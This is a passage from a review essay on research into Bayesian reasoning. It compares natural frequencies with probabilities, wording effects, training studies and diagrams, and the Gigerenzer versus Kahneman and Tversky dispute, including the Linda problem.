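The disagreement about chances is also partly real. Brase and Hill find the format odd because if Mary has one test, she gets one result, and "10 chances" makes sense only to a reader who imagines ten tests, which would be counts again. To test this, Gary Brase gave people problems in chances and in natural frequencies in 2008 and asked them afterwards how they had thought about the numbers. Natural frequencies led to more correct answers. Among the people who received chances, those who had thought of them as frequencies did better than those who had thought of them as probabilities, although both groups had read the same text and needed the same arithmetic.

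The arithmetic and the structure of the printed problem cannot explain this difference, so it is the best evidence that thinking in cases is useful in itself. The meta-analysis also supports this, since fewer people were correct with chances than with natural frequencies. However, Brase's participants chose their own interpretation. People who are better at such problems may also be more likely to imagine cases, in which case the interpretation would reflect their skill rather than cause their success. The wording may also matter, since few people talk about "8 of these 10 chances".

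### Counting the steps

Ayal and Beyth-Marom tested the first explanation by keeping the information in natural frequencies and varying the number of steps needed to solve the problem. They gave 234 Israeli students a version of the mammography problem in which 8 of 10 women with cancer and 92 of 990 women without it test positive. Each student read four sentences, and the number of steps depended on which four they were. The table shows the results for students who had to answer with a count.

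| Steps | What the sentences leave to the solver | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find 8 of the 100 women who test positive | 55.2% |
| 2 | Add 8 and 92 first | 20.7% |
| 3 | Also work out the 8, because the text says that 2 of the 10 test negative | 23.3% |
| 4 | Also work out the 92, because the text says that 898 of the 990 test negative | 10.0% |

If counts were enough, all four versions should have been about equally easy. Girotto and Gonzalez had similarly found that fewer people succeeded when the text gave the number of healthy people with a negative result instead of a positive one, so that the solver needed one more subtraction. This fits poorly with the nested sets account, because the groups were still visible.

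The number of steps doesn't fully explain the results either. Having to add 8 and 92 lowered performance by 34 points here, while the same kind of addition lowered it by only four points in the 1995 experiment. The likely reason is that only the one-step version said that 92 of the 100 women who test positive do not have cancer, which already groups the women by test result, as the question does. Going from two steps to three, which required another addition or subtraction, made no clear difference. Each version had only about 30 students, so the percentages are rough.

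Another of Ayal and Beyth-Marom's experiments compared the two formats when both needed only one step. They told 166 students about a device that classifies insurance claims as honest or dishonest. In the version with counts, 150 of the 200 people classified as dishonest had made a valid claim, so 50 had not. In the version with percentages, 75% of them had made a valid claim, so 25% had not. Students had to answer with either a count or a percentage.

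| Information | Answer as a count | Answer as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | 36.6% correct | 19.5% correct |
| Percentages | 9.5% correct | 33.3% correct |

Percentages worked about as well as counts, as long as the answer was in the same format as the information. When the formats differed, students also took longer, about 95 seconds compared with 71. We would expect this if a problem's difficulty comes from the conversions and calculations it requires, whatever the format.

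The experiment is still not a complete test of the evolutionary explanation. Each group had only about 40 students, so a small advantage for counts could have gone unnoticed. Johnson and Tubau also point out that, in a similar experiment with percentages, the solver only has to subtract one number from 100%. The solver does not have to combine a base rate with anything, which is the hard part of an ordinary Bayesian problem.

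Johnson and Tubau's review also helps explain why the short menu was easier in counts than in probabilities in the 1995 experiments. They note that the short menu in counts requires no arithmetic. A student given counts can write "8 out of 103", while a student given probabilities has to divide .008 by .103.

### Does general ability matter?

If the mind had a separate, automatic mechanism for frequencies, general reasoning ability should have little effect on how well people solve problems stated in natural frequencies. Miroslav Sirota, Marie Juanchich and York Hagmayer tested this in 2014. They measured fluid intelligence with pattern puzzles, asked people how much they liked to think things through, and gave them a short test of whether they check a tempting first answer. Johnson and Tubau report that all three measures predicted success with natural frequencies, but only the first two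 predicted success with probabilities.

Nested sets researchers read such results as evidence that people use general reasoning to work out which group contains which. Natural frequencies do not help everyone. Brase and Hill describe a 2006 study of screening for birth defects in which natural frequencies helped obstetricians but not midwives, pregnant women or their companions.

Brase and Hill reply that a specialised mechanism can still depend on shared resources. A computer has separate programs for text and for spreadsheets, but both slow down when the machine is overloaded. In the same way, a mechanism for frequencies could depend on attention and memory.

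This reply preserves the evolutionary explanation but makes it harder to test. If a specialised mechanism depends on general ability, we should expect the same correlations whether or not the mechanism exists. These studies therefore count against an automatic mechanism but not against one that depends on general ability. They also cannot distinguish between the other two explanations, because able people are better both at arithmetic and at seeing how groups fit together.

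### Reading the problem

Johnson and Tubau think both sides have paid too much attention to formats and too little to what a reader has to do. In their example, 10 of 100 people have an infection, and a test is positive for 6 of these 10 and for 18 of the other 90. The text gives test results for people with and without the infection, but the question is about infection among people who test positive, so the solver has to reverse the information.

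Natural frequencies make half of this easy. The 6 infected people who test positive are also the infected people among those with positive tests, so the text already gives the first number of the answer. To find the second number, 24, the solver has to realise that the relevant group is now everyone with a positive test, and then put that group together from two separate sentences. Many people answer "6 out of 100" instead, using the total that the text mentions first.

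Sirota and colleagues tested how much the wording of the problems matters. They ran seven experiments with 4,909 adults in Britain, using medical problems from earlier research. In the usual wording of one problem, "12 of every 15 such women" have a positive result, and so do "799 out of every 9985 of such women". The clearer version keeps the same numbers but names the group each time and begins the second sentence with "In addition to those 12 women". Its question also mentions the two groups in the same order as the two blanks in the answer.

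| Experiment | Single-event probabilities | Natural frequencies, usual wording | Natural frequencies, clearer wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (diabetes) | 3.4% | 1.0% | 11.2% |
| 4 (Down syndrome) | – | 1.5% | 27.6% |
| 7 (genetic illness) | 0.5% | 4.0% | 13.4% |

With the usual wording, natural frequencies gave no reliable advantage over probabilities. Across the seven experiments, clearer wording raised the share of correct answers by an average of 14.6 percentage points. Sirota and colleagues accepted only exact answers, but looser scoring would not have changed much. In the first experiment, 84 people with the usual wording gave an answer between 1% and 2%, close to the correct 1.9%. Only two of them had the right numbers, and 70 had repeated the base rate of 100 in 10,000.

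The fifth experiment also tested whether the arithmetic was the obstacle. When given the same sums as plain arithmetic, 87% of participants could do them, but only 21% solved the problem even in the clearer wording. Most people could therefore add the two numbers and compare one with the total, but did not know which numbers to add.

The sixth experiment shows most clearly how the explanations fit together. Sirota and colleagues chose numbers that are easy in either format, with a base rate of 10%, a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20%. The share of correct answers was 4.0% with natural frequencies in the usual wording, 4.3% with percentages in the clearer wording, and 22.7% with natural frequencies in the clearer wording. Neither the shorter calculation that natural frequencies allow nor the clearer wording helped much on its own.

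The clearer wording shows the groups, but it also includes the phrase "in addition to", which makes it almost obvious that the reader should add. Some of the improvement may therefore come from revealing a step of the procedure. Sirota and colleagues found that rewording the information helped more than rewording the question (11.2% against 6.0%), but they did not test that phrase separately in the fifth experiment.

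In earlier studies, researchers who compared formats usually had to word each one differently, so some of the differences they put down to format may have come from wording.

### The dispute since 2015

In 2015, Brase and Hill judged that the evidence favoured the ecological rationality account. They argued that it fits with what biologists know about animals and evolution, that its supporters predicted the main effects while their critics explained them afterwards, and that it did better when researchers tested it against the critics' account.

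The second reason is about who deserves credit, but an explanation that comes later can still be right. The third relies heavily on Brase's experiments with pictures. He kept the same text, which gave the problem in chances, and added plain overlapping circles, circles filled with dots, or rows of icons. The icons helped most and the plain circles least, which suggests that people benefit from having things to count. But a group led by Sirota varied how realistic the icons were and found no benefit from realism. In that study, pictures helped only when they clarified a relation between groups that the text had left unclear.

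Several later findings weaken the case for treating counts as special. Fenwick and colleagues describe a study that trained students with either chances or frequencies, together with diagrams. Between 64% and 74% solved problems correctly after training, and about 55% did a week later. The data favoured no difference between the two wordings by about five to one.

In another study, Kunzelmann and colleagues gave advanced medical students diagrams that already showed every combination of disease and test result. The students solved 73% of the problems with probabilities in one kind of diagram and 70% in another, compared with 80% with natural frequencies. Natural frequencies lose most of their advantage when the groups are already drawn and the calculation is already done. These students knew a lot about medical tests, so the result may not apply to patients.

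In a 2024 study, Stegmüller, Binder and Krauss found that people asked for a joint probability did better with probabilities than with natural frequencies in three of the five ways of presenting the problem. If people had a general preference for counts, we would expect counts to help here too. We would not expect this under the first explanation, that counts help by saving steps, because they save none for this question.

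Wrong answers to Bayesian problems seem to come from several rules rather than one vague habit of association, as Gigerenzer and Hoffrage said in their 2007 reply. Woike and colleagues later examined more than 10,000 answers to Bayesian problems. They could match about 64% of the answers to probability problems with one of six specific rules, including Bayes' rule, and this explained the answers better than any single process.

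In their 2026 review, Fenwick and colleagues treat the two accounts as complementary. They regard natural frequencies and nested-set diagrams as aids that make a correct method easier for beginners to find. They also point out that neither account explains the small group of people who solve problems stated in probabilities without help. These people might be using the whole formula or a shortcut that gives the same number, but researchers have hardly studied which.

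## What happens when people convert the format they are given?

People who solve probability problems without help may do so by imagining a group of people and counting, rather than by calculating with probabilities. People given counts can likewise convert them to percentages first. Either group can therefore calculate in either format, which gives four combinations of presentation and processing format.

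One of the 1995 problems shows how much work each case takes. In a population, 0.01% of people are addicted to heroin. All of them have fresh needle pricks, and so do 0.19% of the people who are not addicted. How likely is it that a person with fresh needle pricks is addicted? In natural frequencies, 10 out of 100,000 people are addicted, all 10 have fresh needle pricks, and so do 190 of the other 99,990. The answer is 10 out of 200, or 5%.

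- A solver who receives counts and calculates with counts adds 10 and 190, then divides 10 by 200. This takes two operations.
- A solver who receives probabilities and calculates with probabilities uses Bayes' formula. This takes five operations, including .9999 × .0019.
- A solver who receives probabilities and calculates with counts first picks a number of people, say 100,000. Of these, 0.01% is 10, and all 10 have needle pricks. That leaves 99,990 people, and 0.19% of them is about 190. The solver then adds and divides as above, for a total of six operations.
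- A solver who receives counts and calculates with probabilities divides 10 by 100,000, 10 by 10, and 190 by 99,990 to get the three rates, then uses the formula. This takes eight operations.

Turning counts into probabilities is wasted effort. Turning probabilities into counts can help, even though it takes one more operation than Bayes' formula, because each intermediate result is a number of people and the solver can see which group it describes.

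### Students who turned counts back into probabilities

Weber and colleagues gave this problem, and one about drunk drivers and car accidents, to 180 students at the University of Regensburg, most of whom were training to teach mathematics. Each student solved one problem in probabilities and the other in natural frequencies, for a total of 360 solutions. The students had calculators and wrote down every step.

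Problems given in counts usually ask "How many of these people...?" and leave blanks for an answer in the form "__ out of __", which steers people towards counting. Weber and colleagues asked for a proportion instead, because a student can give a proportion as 5% or as 10 out of 200. In the probability versions, they mentioned a sample of 100,000 people to give students a starting number if they wanted to count. When a student's notes contained both formats, the researchers looked at how the student found the total number of people with the evidence, and classified the calculation as using frequencies if the student added two counts or probabilities if the student multiplied two probabilities.

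| Format given | Format used | Share of solutions in the given format | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural frequencies | Natural frequencies | 51% | 61% |
| Natural frequencies | Probabilities | 49% | 9% |
| Probabilities | Natural frequencies | 18% | 53% |
| Probabilities | Probabilities | 82% | 13% |

Almost half of the students who received counts converted them into probabilities, losing the advantage of counts, and almost always failed. The students who kept the counts did well. Overall, students solved 36% of the problems given in counts. Of every 100 solutions to these problems, about 64 were wrong, and in about 45 of those the student had converted the counts.

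Students who calculated with counts did well whichever format they were given. In a statistical model that included both factors, the format a student used predicted success, while the format given made no reliable difference on its own. Students who calculated with counts did have an additional advantage when the text also used counts. Weber and colleagues ran the study in 2016 and got the same results with new students in 2017 and 2018.

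The students chose their own method, so those who chose counts might have been better at mathematics. Weber and colleagues could partly check this. Students training to teach at the Gymnasium, the academic track of German secondary schools, take more mathematics than the others, and they solved 50% of the problems compared with 21%. But they used counts in 32% of their solutions, about as often as the other students (35%). General mathematical ability therefore doesn't seem to explain who chose counts, although a more specific skill might, such as experience with this type of problem. The 53% in the table also comes from only about 33 solutions.

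Weber and colleagues wanted to explain why only 24% of people succeed with natural frequencies in the basic study of the meta-analysis. Conversion is probably part of the reason, but a smaller part than in Regensburg, because most earlier researchers asked for an answer in counts and few of their participants had studied as much probability as future mathematics teachers. Conversion also doesn't explain why 39% of the students who stayed with counts got the answer wrong.

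### Habit from school

Weber and colleagues explain the conversion by the Einstellung effect, a tendency to keep using a familiar method when a simpler one is available. The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with water jars. Suppose you have jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 litres and need 100 litres. You can fill the largest jar, pour off 21 litres, and then pour off 3 litres twice. If the jars hold 23, 49 and 3 litres and you need 20, the same method works, but it is easier to fill the 23-litre jar and pour off 3. Luchins taught people the long method on the first few problems, and most kept using it when a short one would do. Many failed a later problem that only the short method could solve.

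German students practise the long method for Bayesian problems, calculating with probabilities, throughout secondary school. Weber and colleagues found that Bavarian textbooks often use probabilities even when a problem gives counts, and use counts less and less in the higher grades. In training courses, they found that most mathematics teachers had never heard of natural frequencies.

A student might convert counts into probabilities because that seems to be the only way to solve the problem, the easiest way, or the only way a teacher would accept. Weber and colleagues call the last reason a "phobia" of frequencies and argue that it has no mathematical basis, since one can define natural frequencies with the same structure and properties as probabilities. They did not ask students why they converted, so their experiment cannot show which reason applied.

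The students seem to have chosen their format as soon as they read the problem. Every problem came with a tree diagram or a request to draw one, and some students who received a tree with counts wrote probabilities along its branches. Weber and colleagues suspect that the tree reminded students of the probability trees they had drawn at school. If so, a diagram that normally helps people may have encouraged the wrong calculation here.

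### Teaching people to convert probabilities into counts

Only 18% of the students turned probabilities into counts, but people can learn to do it. Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer ran the best-known training study in 2001, and Fenwick and colleagues summarise the results. Some participants learned to insert probabilities into Bayes' rule, and others learned to build a grid or a tree of natural frequencies. Hardly anyone could solve the problems before training. At the end of it, about 60% of answers were correct with the rule and between 75% and 90% with natural frequencies. Five weeks later, the rule group had dropped to about 20%, while the natural frequency group still did very well.

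A plausible reason is that someone who forgets part of the formula has no way to recover it, while someone who remembers to imagine 1,000 people can work out the rest. The tree shape does not explain the result, because the benefits of training with probability trees also faded over time.

Motivation also made a large difference. When Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer offered a reward for good results, participants trained with the rule still solved about 70% of the problems weeks later. Some said in interviews that they had practised in the meantime. People can therefore retain the rule too, but they have to keep using it.

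Stephanie Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage compared the two methods in a one-hour class for medical students. Two months later, 47% of the students who had learned to build frequency trees solved a problem correctly, compared with 16% of those who had learned the formula.

A much shorter lesson has more modest effects. Hoffrage and colleagues gave 78 advanced medical students a two-page instruction sheet about the mammography problem. One group learned to use Bayes' rule, and another learned to turn the probabilities into a frequency tree. A further group received the problem in natural frequencies from the start and learned to solve it with the tree. The students then tried two harder problems, one with three possible test results and one with two tests. The first two groups received these problems in probabilities and solved between 18% and 40% of them, according to Fenwick and colleagues. The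 group that received natural frequencies solved between 73% and 81%. The short lesson taught students how to use a tree, but most could not yet build one from probabilities for a new, more complicated problem.

Nicole Steib and colleagues tested four longer, computer-based courses with 515 students of law and medicine. All four worked, but students who were already good at mathematics gained more. Steib and colleagues call this a Matthew effect, after the line in the Gospel of Matthew that whoever has will be given more.

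### Sorting cards

People can also solve these problems without training if they have something to handle. *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Vallée-Tourangeau, Abadie and Vallée-Tourangeau, 2015) used a problem about 20 pupils. Twelve watch too much television, and 6 of these 12 wear glasses. Of the other 8 pupils, 2 wear glasses. The task is to work out what share of the pupils with glasses watch too much television, which is 6 out of 8, or 75%.

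Half of the participants had only pen and paper. The other half also received a pack of 20 cards, one for each pupil. The front of each card showed a television or a bicycle, and the back showed a child with or without glasses. The experimenter shuffled the cards and told participants to arrange them in a way that helped them understand the problem, but did not explain how to solve it.

| Information in the text | Pen and paper | Pen, paper and cards |
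|---|---|---|
| Natural frequencies (90 people) | 52% correct | 73% correct |
| Probabilities (another 90 people) | 9% correct | 57% correct |

With cards, people who read about probabilities did about as well as people who read natural frequencies and had no cards. The experimenter noted what 27 people in the probability experiment did with their first pack, and 16 of them solved the problem. Nine of the 16 first separated televisions from bicycles and then divided each pile by glasses. The other seven first picked out the children with glasses, turned those cards over and counted the televisions. They had rearranged the children in the order the question requires, which a reader of the text has to do mentally.

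However, the cards already provided most of the conversion. Each pack contained exactly 12 televisions, 6 of them with glasses on the back, so it was a natural sample of the pupils in the problem. Participants did not have to invent a group of people or work out how many belonged in each part of it, only trust that the pack matched the percentages. The experiment shows that people readily calculate with counts when they have both formats, but it provides less evidence about whether they could produce the counts themselves.

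In later experiments, Vallée-Tourangeau and colleagues found that cards still helped when the numbers in the problem did not match the pack exactly. Showing every group on the cards, or laying them out so that people could count them, was not enough. Participants who spent more time moving the cards did better than those who mostly pointed at them. Moving the cards may help people think, but people who already know how to solve the problem also have more reason to move them.

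Letting people manipulate a display on a screen has had less consistent effects. *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* (Cui, Lo and Liu, 2023) describes a study in which interactive features sometimes made people worse at Bayesian problems. The effect depended on the technique and on people's spatial ability.

### Trees, tables and icons

People can also convert a problem by drawing a diagram, and the kind they choose determines how much calculation is left. The three most common kinds are trees, 2×2 tables and icon arrays.

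A solver using a tree with probabilities on its branches still has to multiply along the branches and add the results. If the tree contains counts, only the last addition and division remain. Medical students who worked with frequency trees were more accurate and took less time per correct answer (Binder, Krauss and colleagues, 2021, *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*). A double tree also includes a tree that starts with the test results, so the solver no longer needs to do the addition.

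A **2×2 table** has one row for each test result and one column for each state of health, with totals at the edges. In the mammography problem, the row for positive tests contains 8 and 95, with a total of 103. A table of probabilities has .8%, 9.5% and 10.3% in the same places. Such a table shows how often a test result and a state of health occur together, but the solver would have to calculate the hit rate.

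An **icon array** shows one small picture for each person, coloured or marked by group. The solver may have to count the pictures but has almost nothing to calculate.

A diagram alone is not enough. Cui and colleagues report a study of problems with text, trees and 2×2 tables in which participants solved 42% of the natural-frequency versions and 5% of the probability versions. The meta-analysis found that drawings helped as much with probabilities as with natural frequencies, but it did not distinguish drawings by what they contained.

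Icon arrays did best in several of the comparisons that Cui and colleagues review. They beat overlapping circles in Brase's experiments, and in other comparisons they beat roulette wheels and unit squares, which are squares divided into areas proportional to the size of each group. Eye-tracking research also found that icon arrays make it easier for people to pick out the important information. But in one study, only 20% of participants solved the mammography problem, and none of the diagrams helped reliably. Although 89% said they had used the diagrams, some found them confusing and others doubted that they were accurate. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency* (2023), a study of training for medical students, also describes the evidence on which diagram works best as mixed.

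Part of the reason may be that people process the same picture in different ways. Cui and colleagues mention research suggesting that people with good number skills count the icons, while people with weaker skills usually don't. For someone who only looks at how much of the picture is coloured, an icon array works more like a unit square.

Switching between formats can also lower understanding. Tiede and Gaissmaier (2023), in *How Do People Process Different Representations of Statistical Information*, asked 665 people about the benefits and side effects of six medicines. The questions were about how common an effect was and did not require Bayes' theorem. Time pressure harmed people who used icon arrays more than people who used numbers, which suggests that icons take more effort to process. People understood the information less well when three medicines came with icons and three with numbers,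 and their decisions favoured the medicines with icons. Converting helped here too, since mixing the formats no longer lowered understanding when participants first translated the icons into numbers.

One participant in the 1995 studies solved problems by cutting up a beam, and Jeffrey Starns and colleagues turned this method into a diagram of two bars whose lengths represent the base rate and its complement. The solver shades the first bar in proportion to the hit rate and the second in proportion to the false alarm rate, then compares the shaded lengths to get the odds. People improved after learning the method from a short video, and they still did better when they no longer had the bars. The method is less useful for very rare conditions, because one of the bars becomes too short to see. The diagram requires no counts or multiplication, so turning probabilities into counts is not the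 only useful conversion.

### How experienced solvers choose

Fenwick and colleagues argue in their 2026 review that researchers have learned a lot about why people fail at Bayesian problems and little about how people succeed. They use Gigerenzer's idea of an adaptive toolbox, a collection of methods from which a person picks one to suit the situation. They propose that successful solvers draw on five kinds of tools:

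- formal methods, such as Bayes' rule and odds;
- representations, such as trees and tables, which an experienced person can imagine without drawing;
- ways of working out which group the question is about;
- causal explanations of the numbers;
- reading skills that help to turn a text into a model of the problem.

Fenwick and colleagues illustrate the causal tools with an experiment by Tevye Krynski and Joshua Tenenbaum. The share of correct answers rose from 16% to 42% when participants were told that harmless cysts can cause a positive mammogram. Other researchers later found that causal explanations sometimes reduced people's errors but often did not lead them to the exact answer.

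Fenwick and colleagues offer the list as a proposal, without new data, and say that nobody has yet specified or tested how solvers choose among these tools. Some evidence about strategies comes from Woike and colleagues, who matched people's answers to six rules and ran follow-up experiments in *Heterogeneity of Rules in Bayesian Reasoning* (2023). People whose answers fitted Bayes' rule usually reported using all three numbers in the problem, and they took longer than people who used simpler rules. Fenwick and colleagues point out that this doesn't show how they combined the numbers. Someone who imagines 1,000 women also uses all three and gets the same answer as someone who uses the formula.

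Experts would be the best people to study because they solve these problems reliably. *Rethinking Rationality*, a conference poster by Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2024), compared 31 experts in mathematics and statistics with 33 other academics and 55 students. The experts were correct 90.3% of the time, the other academics 30.3% and the students 12.3%. The abstract does not specify the format of the problems. In the 2026 review, the same researchers report that mathematical experts can do very well with difficult probability formats, but the full study is still in preparation. If this finding holds up, experts depend less on the format they are given. They may be good at the formula, or they may convert the problem so quickly that its original format hardly matters.

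Expertise can also make people less flexible. Weber and colleagues cite research showing that even chess experts overlook a simple solution when a familiar one comes to mind first. The students in their own study, who had practiced with probabilities for years, converted counts into probabilities.

The most direct evidence on practice comes from a trial with 231 medical students in South Korea, where medical schools usually teach the conditional probability formula. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training for medical students' estimation*, randomly assigned the students to a 15-minute video about either frequency trees or the formula. All the test problems used probabilities, and students chose from four answers. About 60% of the students had already taken classes on the accuracy of tests.

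| Test | Frequency tree | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| All students, straight after the video | 87.1% correct | 86.0% correct |
| All students, one month later | 72.4% | 68.1% |
| Students without earlier classes, one month later | 74.9% | 58.7% |
| Students without earlier classes, non-medical problems, one month later | 82.9% | 66.1% |

For the whole group, the differences between the two videos were small enough to be due to chance. Among students without earlier classes, the tree worked better, by 16 percentage points on medical problems and 17 on others. Students who already knew the formula often did at least as well with it as with the tree.

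These figures are higher than in most experiments because students could choose answers from a list. Even before the videos, 69% of their answers were correct. Kim and colleagues decided to compare students with and without earlier classes only after they had designed the trial, and 55 students did not complete the test a month later. The result therefore needs repeating, but it fits Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's finding that people remember the rule if they keep practising it.

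The best format for a solver therefore depends on what that solver has practised, but people can be familiar with a format and still be unable to use it. The students in Regensburg chose probabilities because they had worked with them for years, yet this experience did not make them successful. Most people do not reliably solve these problems with the formula, and for them turning the numbers into counts is the better method. Kim and colleagues recommend that medical schools teach this method early, before students get used to the formula.

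## What does a wrong answer show about a reasoner's abilities?

Ward Edwards, who ran some of the first experiments on Bayesian reasoning, thought that people revise their judgements much as Bayes' theorem requires, but too cautiously. In 1972, Kahneman and Tversky disagreed, writing that a person who weighs evidence "is not Bayesian at all". Twenty years later, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould put the common view more bluntly when he wrote that human minds are "not built" to follow the laws of probability.

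Gigerenzer and Hoffrage attack the reasoning behind this conclusion, which goes roughly as follows:

1. People mostly fail Bayesian problems.
2. A mind with a Bayesian algorithm would mostly solve them.
3. So the mind has no Bayesian algorithm.

Gigerenzer argues that a wrong answer doesn't show that a reasoner lacks the right algorithm. Suppose we give a device Roman numerals to test whether it has an algorithm for multiplication, and it returns mostly garbage. The device may still multiply correctly in Arabic numerals, so we can't conclude that it lacks the algorithm. Similarly, a mind might have a Bayesian algorithm that works on counts, and experimenters who use only percentages would miss it.

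A system that fails to multiply Roman numerals may have an algorithm that works in another notation, or it may be unable to multiply in any notation. Failure in one format therefore doesn't show whether the system has the algorithm.

If a problem is in a format that an algorithm doesn't handle, a wrong answer is weak evidence that the reasoner lacks the algorithm. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 200 reasoners have an algorithm for counts. When a problem is stated in percentages, 90 of those with the algorithm and 95 of those without it fail. Of the 185 who fail, 90 have the algorithm, or 49%, so failing barely changes the 50% chance that a reasoner has it. When the problem is stated in counts, 50 of those with the algorithm and 95 of those without it fail. Only 50 of these 145 have the algorithm, or 34%, so failure is stronger evidence that a reasoner lacks it.

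### Could the argument excuse any failure?

In a passage that Collins reproduces, Gigerenzer gives L. Jonathan Cohen's list of what can keep people from applying their sound statistical rules. The last item, "some other competence-inhibiting factor", makes Cohen's view almost impossible to refute, because any wrong answer could be due to a factor nobody has identified yet.

Format could become the same kind of excuse. If a person fails with percentages, then with counts, and then with a pack of cards, someone defending their ability can always say that the right format hasn't been tried yet.

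Gigerenzer and Hoffrage predicted which format would help. Their claim would have failed if people had done no better with natural frequencies than with probabilities, or if relative frequencies had helped just as much. They found neither result in their 1995 experiments.

But once a theory has identified the right format, wrong answers in that format can't be blamed on the format. In the standard menu of the 1995 study, natural frequencies raised the share of correct answers by 30 percentage points, so the format argument accounts for about 30 answers in every hundred. More than half of the answers were wrong even with natural frequencies, and these need another explanation, such as the confusing wording that Sirota and colleagues found or a real gap in understanding.

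### Was the ability there all along?

When a person divides 8 by the sum of 8 and 95 and gets the right answer, we could say that the person had a Bayesian algorithm all along, or that the experimenter set an easier problem.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage point out that the formula for counts corresponds to a proposition in Thomas Bayes's original essay of 1763, while the textbook formula with three rates does not appear there. This history gives their argument some support, but the same division also gives the share of 103 people with umbrellas who are wearing hats, and few people would call that a test of Bayesian reasoning.

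If a teacher lays out three rows of 31 beans and a child counts 93, the child has found three times 31, but the teacher has done part of the work. A child who lays out the rows without help has shown more ability. Similarly, in most experiments with natural frequencies, the psychologist does part of the work by presenting the information in that form.

The imaginary physician in the 1995 paper is more impressive because she sorted a lifetime of patients herself. Kahneman and Tversky doubted that real people learn this well from experience. They cited a 1988 experiment by Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower, in which participants diagnosed 250 patients from four symptoms and were told the correct diagnosis each time. One disease accounted for 75% of cases and the other for 25%. Participants then estimated how often patients with each symptom had the rarer disease. According to Kahneman and Tversky,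 they completely disregarded how common the diseases were.

Gigerenzer (1996) replied in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* that Gluck and Bower themselves had described the base rates as "not ignored, only underused", and that a researcher who repeated the study found no conclusive evidence of systematic neglect. So people probably learn something about base rates from seeing cases, but this experiment gives no reason to think they match the physician.

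The simplest explanation for the successes is that most adults can count, add and compare a part with a whole, and that these skills are enough when a problem is given in natural frequencies. The successes refute the claim that untrained people cannot reach Bayesian answers at all, but they are not evidence of a special algorithm that percentages had obscured.

### People who cannot convert

If a calculator cannot read Roman numerals, we would say that it lacks a converter, not that it is bad at multiplication. But if all our bills came in Roman numerals, the calculator would be useless to us without a converter.

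Physicians are in a similar position, because medical textbooks usually give the accuracy of tests in percentages. A doctor might solve the mammography problem with counts but tell a patient 80% after reading the percentages. This doctor understands that the answer is a share of the women who test positive and has a method for finding it, but is missing the step of converting 1%, 80% and 9.6% into 10, 8 and 95 women. Another doctor might make this conversion correctly and then divide 8 by 1,000, which shows a different gap, in knowing which group the question is about.

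People who cannot convert probabilities into natural frequencies lack part of the ability they need in practice. But the missing part is much smaller than "a Bayesian algorithm", and the training studies suggest that many people can learn it in an hour or two.

### The Linda problem

The dispute over what errors show was most heated over the Linda problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in the early 1980s. Participants read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in antinuclear demonstrations. They then judged whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

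- Linda is a bank teller.
- Linda is both a bank teller and an active feminist.

Of 142 participants, 85% judged it more probable that Linda is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so being a feminist bank teller cannot be more probable. This judgment violates the conjunction rule, and psychologists call the error the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman attributed it to the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge how probable something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. On this account, participants made the error because Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller.

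In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, Gigerenzer (1991) put the question in terms of frequencies, asking how many of 100 people who fit Linda's description are bank tellers, and how many are bank tellers and active in the feminist movement. In one experiment, with 44 people in each version, 91% broke the conjunction rule when asked about probabilities and 22% when asked about frequencies. In another, with 23 people in each version, the shares were 83% and 17%. These figures come from a 1988 paper by Klaus Fiedler, though writers sometimes credit them to Gigerenzer. Gigerenzer argued that representativeness could not explain the change, because Linda resembles a feminist just as much in both versions. He concluded that "the mind acts as if it were a frequentist".

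Tversky and Kahneman had found the same effect in 1983 and explained it differently. They asked how many of 100 men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and how many were over 55 and had had one. Only 25% of participants broke the rule, compared with 65% of those who estimated percentages. When the questions were in the opposite order, 11% broke it. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that thinking about 100 men makes it easier to notice that one group is part of the other. People may still start from resemblance, but correct themselves when they notice this.

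The Linda problem also differs from the Roman numerals example because it contains no numbers to combine. Counts shorten the calculation in the mammography problem from five operations to two, but the Linda problem has no calculation to shorten. The drop in errors between its two versions therefore can't support the argument about algorithms. It fits Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, or the view that the two versions ask different questions.

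### Answers to a different question

Gigerenzer defended the second view in 1996. In ordinary English, "probable" can mean "plausible", and a plausible story about Linda should mention her politics. Between 20% and 50% of participants in several studies seemed to take "Linda is a bank teller" to imply that she is not active in the feminist movement. On that reading, choosing "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" does not break a rule of probability. Gigerenzer called such inferences "extraordinarily intelligent processes".

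This explains some of the errors but probably not all. When Tversky and Kahneman reworded the first statement to say explicitly that Linda might or might not be a feminist, the share of people who broke the rule fell from 82% to 57%. When they asked people which statement they would bet on, 56% broke the rule.

A clearer case is a problem in which participants read a short description of a man, supposedly drawn at random from descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and judged how likely he was to be an engineer. Kahneman and Tversky found that people's answers hardly changed when the numbers were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Gigerenzer and two colleagues repeated the experiment but let participants draw the descriptions blindly from an urn. The participants' answers were then closer to those given by Bayes' theorem than to those expected if they had ignored the base rate. The numbers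 and their format were the same, but participants had now seen for themselves that the draw was random, which matters because the base rate may not apply without a random draw.

### The 1996 exchange

Kahneman and Tversky answered Gigerenzer in *Psychological Review* in 1996. He replied in the same issue, and both sides added postscripts. Collins goes through the exchange point by point in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*.

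Kahneman and Tversky first objected that frequencies do not remove the errors. They had asked people how many seven-letter words in four pages of text have "n" as the next-to-last letter, and later how many end in "ing". Every word that ends in "ing" has "n" as its next-to-last letter, but the median estimate was almost three times as high for the "ing" words, which are easier to think of.

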